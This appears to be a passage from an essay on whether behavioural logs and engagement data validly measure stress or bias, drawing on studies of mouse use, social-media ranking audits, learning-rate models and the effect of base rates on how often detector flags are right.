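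*Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (2021) used seven weeks of data from 70 employees and found that their balance between speed and accuracy changed when they reported stress. But when Freihaut and Göritz reanalysed the data, they could not reliably predict stress in observations the algorithm had not been trained on.

In *One does not fit all* (2025), Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues recorded mouse, keyboard and heart data from 36 office workers over eight weeks. Models trained on other people's data predicted a new person's reported stress with a correlation of only 0.078. Personal models based on mouse and keyboard data reached 0.188, and the best combinations of model and data reached 0.296. Part of that last increase may come from selecting the best results among many combinations.

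*An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* (2023) reported a more encouraging result earlier, in a simulated office, where mouse and keyboard data gave an F1 score of 0.625 for perceived stress. That score and the field correlation of 0.078 are on different scales, so they are not directly comparable, but a correlation that weak has almost no practical use.

When two measures disagree, either may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better evidence of rigidity than behaviour on a psychological test, so treating the psychiatrist's rating as the truth would be arbitrary. Questionnaires have similar problems. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures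 is unknown because few researchers have tested it rigorously.

A new measure can turn out to be better than the measure first used to validate it. People had reason to trust thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, gave stable melting points, and fitted a theory of heat. A log-based measure of stress could prove better than self-reports in the same way, but it would need comparable evidence.

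### No response to states it should ignore

A measure of stress should respond to stress itself, not to everything that tends to accompany it. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* acknowledges that a difficult task could both cause stress and change how people use the mouse. A score that rises whenever someone opens a complicated spreadsheet might therefore agree with self-reported stress for much of the day but still be measuring difficulty. Researchers could test this by comparing scores from easy and difficult tasks during which people report the same level of stress. If the score measures stress, it should be the same for both.

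Reading time has a similar problem as a sign of confirmation bias. In *Bias-Aware Systems*, Boonprakong, Chen and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia read statements about climate change, feminism, multiculturalism and progressive politics, and tracked their eye movements, skin conductance and blood oxygen in the brain. People spent longer on statements they disagreed with. Some earlier studies had found the opposite, and others had found no difference.

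A researcher could explain either shorter or longer reading times for opposing views as confirmation bias, since people might avoid those views or linger to find fault with them. If both count as confirmation bias, no reading time can be evidence against it. The brain measurements also depended on interest in the topic, since opposing statements produced more activity especially in people with little interest. These signals may help show that a statement conflicts with someone's opinion, but a person can notice a conflict without being biased.

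Eckstein and colleagues found that even in carefully fitted models, the parameters did not isolate specific cognitive processes. They combined 15 model parameters with 39 features of behaviour, such as accuracy and response time, and looked for the main ways people differed. The largest difference accounted for 25 percent of the variation and separated accurate, engaged participants from those who responded slowly and missed trials. In every task, the less engaged participants tended to have lower learning rates for good outcomes and to choose more randomly, so a low learning rate may partly reflect boredom.

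### Changing the state on purpose

An experiment can test whether a measure changes when the state does. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse* (2021), 994 people did four mouse tasks under either high-stress or low-stress conditions. The high-stress group reported slightly but consistently more stress, but their mouse use did not clearly differ from that of the low-stress group. This suggests that mouse use is a poor indicator of mild stress. It does not rule out an effect of severe stress, because the experiment created only a small difference in stress.

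Biechy and colleagues' proposal to make a person's favourite option fail is another test of this type. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) used time pressure to test the more common assumption that people want whatever they click on. If clicks measure only what people want, hurrying people should not change whose recommendations they seem to prefer. But psychologists have found that people tend to favour their own group more in quick decisions than in slow ones, so Agan and colleagues expected hurried choices to exaggerate that preference.

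In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set of 42. Every film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, chosen to suggest a particular race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for certain names. Some people had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

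Hurried people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For unhurried people, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant. This fits the prediction, though the 1.7-point gap between the two conditions is less certain than the effect among hurried people alone.

The second experiment did not support the prediction. Among 753 white men, the advantage for their own group was 0.5 points with time pressure and 0.8 without it, and neither figure was statistically significant.

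Agan and colleagues also trained separate ranking algorithms on the hurried and unhurried choices and tested both on the same new group of people. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for the one trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the choices had shown no significant favouritism.

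They explain this by saying that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. That is possible, but averaging does not remove a chance pattern in the training data. An algorithm that has learned such a pattern applies it to every new user, and the result can look like a highly significant bias. Repeating the experiment with new participants and training new algorithms on their choices would help distinguish the two explanations.

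### Quick and deliberate choices on Facebook

Agan and colleagues then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, while People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey, 300 users said they thought more about friend suggestions than about posts on all nine measures, including mental effort and how carefully they chose. The difference on a combined index was 0.22 standard deviations. If quick behaviour exaggerates favouritism, the exaggeration should be greater in the feed than in the suggestions.

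In the US audit, 662 users shared their screens with interviewers, who recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who posted. Users rated how much they wanted to see each person's post from 1 to 7. The researchers also studied the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of these users, who rated how familiar each suggested person was. An audit of 200 users in India used the same design but compared Hindus and Muslims.

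The table shows how many places higher the algorithms ranked people from the user's own group when the user's ratings were the same:

| | News Feed | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 | No detectable difference |
| India, by religion | 1.11 | About 0.2, not significant |

The American result for friend suggestions is fairly precise and makes an advantage of more than 0.19 places unlikely. The Indian result is much less precise, since the data are compatible with an advantage of more than 0.8 places.

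Users rated posts from both groups similarly, so the feed did not match their stated preferences. For 104 American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Own-group posts made up 44.7 percent of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten in their feed, and 59.9 percent of the last ten they had responded to. Some of the increase from 50.5 to 59.9 percent comes from the feed, because people can respond only to posts they see.

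Users probably did not hide a preference for their own group. None of the 50 people the researchers asked about the study's purpose mentioned race, and hiding a preference would have meant keeping track of ratings across dozens of posts.

It is harder to show that quick decisions caused the difference between the algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the friend suggestions and the time-pressure experiment as evidence for this. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and outsiders cannot inspect them. The audit also controlled for wanting to see a post in one case and recognising a person in the other, which are not equivalent. The experiment varied only time pressure, but its prediction held for people's choices in only one of two attempts. The audits are therefore good evidence that the feed's rankings differ from what users say they want, but weaker evidence that quick decisions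 are the reason.

### The same meaning across tasks and groups

A measure validated by an experiment in one setting may reflect something else in another. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, whose algorithm predicts engagement such as replies and retweets. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

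Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. Predicted engagement was therefore a weak sign of what people wanted overall, and it was misleading for political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, so people may have engaged with some of them out of annoyance.

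Milli and colleagues then built a new list for each user from the tweets that user had rated highest. This list contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly changed. On Facebook, deliberate ratings had shown little favouritism by race or religion, but on Twitter they favoured the user's own political side, so a correction for hasty choices about race might not work for politics.

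The comparison is limited because each new list drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents for users to prefer.

Eckstein and colleagues found that the meaning of a learning rate also changed with the task. The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.22 in a task where participants matched butterflies with flowers and the right choice was rewarded 70 percent of the time. It was 0.77 in a task where they looked for coins in two boxes. The right box gave a coin 75 percent of the time, the wrong one never did, and the two occasionally switched. It was 0.07 in a task where they learned which button went with each picture and the feedback was always accurate. Learning rates varied more between tasks than between people.

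The learning rate for bad outcomes changed differently with age in the two tasks. It was lowest at around 13 to 15 in the box task, but rose steadily into early adulthood in the picture task. A researcher who had used only one task could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how teenagers learn.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a box is the right one should still be 69 percent sure after finding it empty once (0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1)), even ignoring the chance that the boxes have switched. In the picture task, one failure proves the button wrong. Learning little from bad outcomes is therefore sensible in the box task but a mistake in the picture task, although the same low learning rate could look like confirmation bias in both.

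Some estimates carried over to similar tasks. People who chose more randomly in the butterfly task tended to do so in the other two, but randomness in the box task did not predict randomness in the picture task. An estimate from one part of a person's job may likewise apply to closely related work but not to the rest of the job.

Biases can be equally sensitive to the task. For *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading*, Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank headlines, recall a news feed and judge the reliability of posts. The design of the task influenced whether confirmation bias appeared, so the result of one task is not enough evidence to call someone "a confirmation-biased reader".

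Comparisons between groups can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach cite research finding that men on dating sites overstate their height more often than women and by more. The stated heights might still put the men roughly in order, but they would exaggerate the difference between men and women. A phone app might treat long hours at home as a sign of depression, which could work for people who usually commute to an office but fail for those who work from home or care for a relative. Researchers need to check that a measure works within each group and that the same score means the same thing in different groups.

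### From a measure to a verdict about one person

Even a measure that passes every test can be wrong about most of the people it singles out. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of biased analysts (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 80 percent of unbiased analysts unflagged (its *specificity*). If 10 percent of 1,000 analysts are biased, the results are:

| | Biased | Not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
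| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Of the 260 flagged analysts, 80, or 31 percent, have the bias. The detector is right about 80 percent of people in each group, but unbiased people account for most of the flags because there are nine times as many of them. If half of all analysts were biased, the same detector would be right about 80 percent of those it flagged.

This imaginary detector is also probably better than many real ones. Its flags would correlate at 0.41 with the true state, while the correlations in the office study of stress ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. The two kinds of correlation are not strictly comparable, but the difference gives little reason to think that 80 percent is a pessimistic assumption.

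With a prevalence of 10 percent and the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 91 percent for a flag to be right half the time, and 99 percent for nine times in ten. Testing people again could help. If the errors were independent, a second test would again flag 64 of the 80 biased analysts but only 36 of the 180 unbiased ones, so 64 percent of those flagged twice would be biased. But errors in a work log often have lasting causes. An analyst whose manager has assigned her four sales regions will concentrate on them every month, and a second test will probably flag her again.

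Error rates may also differ between groups, and a company that knew only the average would not notice. If specificity were 90 percent for full-time analysts and 70 percent for part-time ones, a flag would be right 47 percent of the time for the first group and 23 percent for the second.

A manager who told all 260 flagged analysts that they were biased would be wrong more than twice as often as right. With a real detector, the manager usually could not calculate this error rate, because without labels nobody knows the detector's sensitivity, its specificity or how common the bias is.

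The manager can still tell an analyst what the log recorded, for example that she has opened customer records from only four of ten regions since January. That is true whether or not she is biased, and she can reply that a colleague handles the other regions. A formal finding that she is biased would need evidence about her in particular, such as how she responds when the software presents the regions in random order.

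How accurate a flag must be also depends on what the company does with it. With 180 mistaken flags for every 80 correct ones, acting on them is worthwhile only if the benefit to each biased analyst is more than 2.25 times the harm to each unbiased one. A reminder listing the unopened regions could easily meet that condition, since it takes a few seconds to read, but a note in a personnel file probably could not. The company could also show the reminder to all 1,000 analysts, which would reach the 20 biased analysts the detector missed without calling anyone biased.
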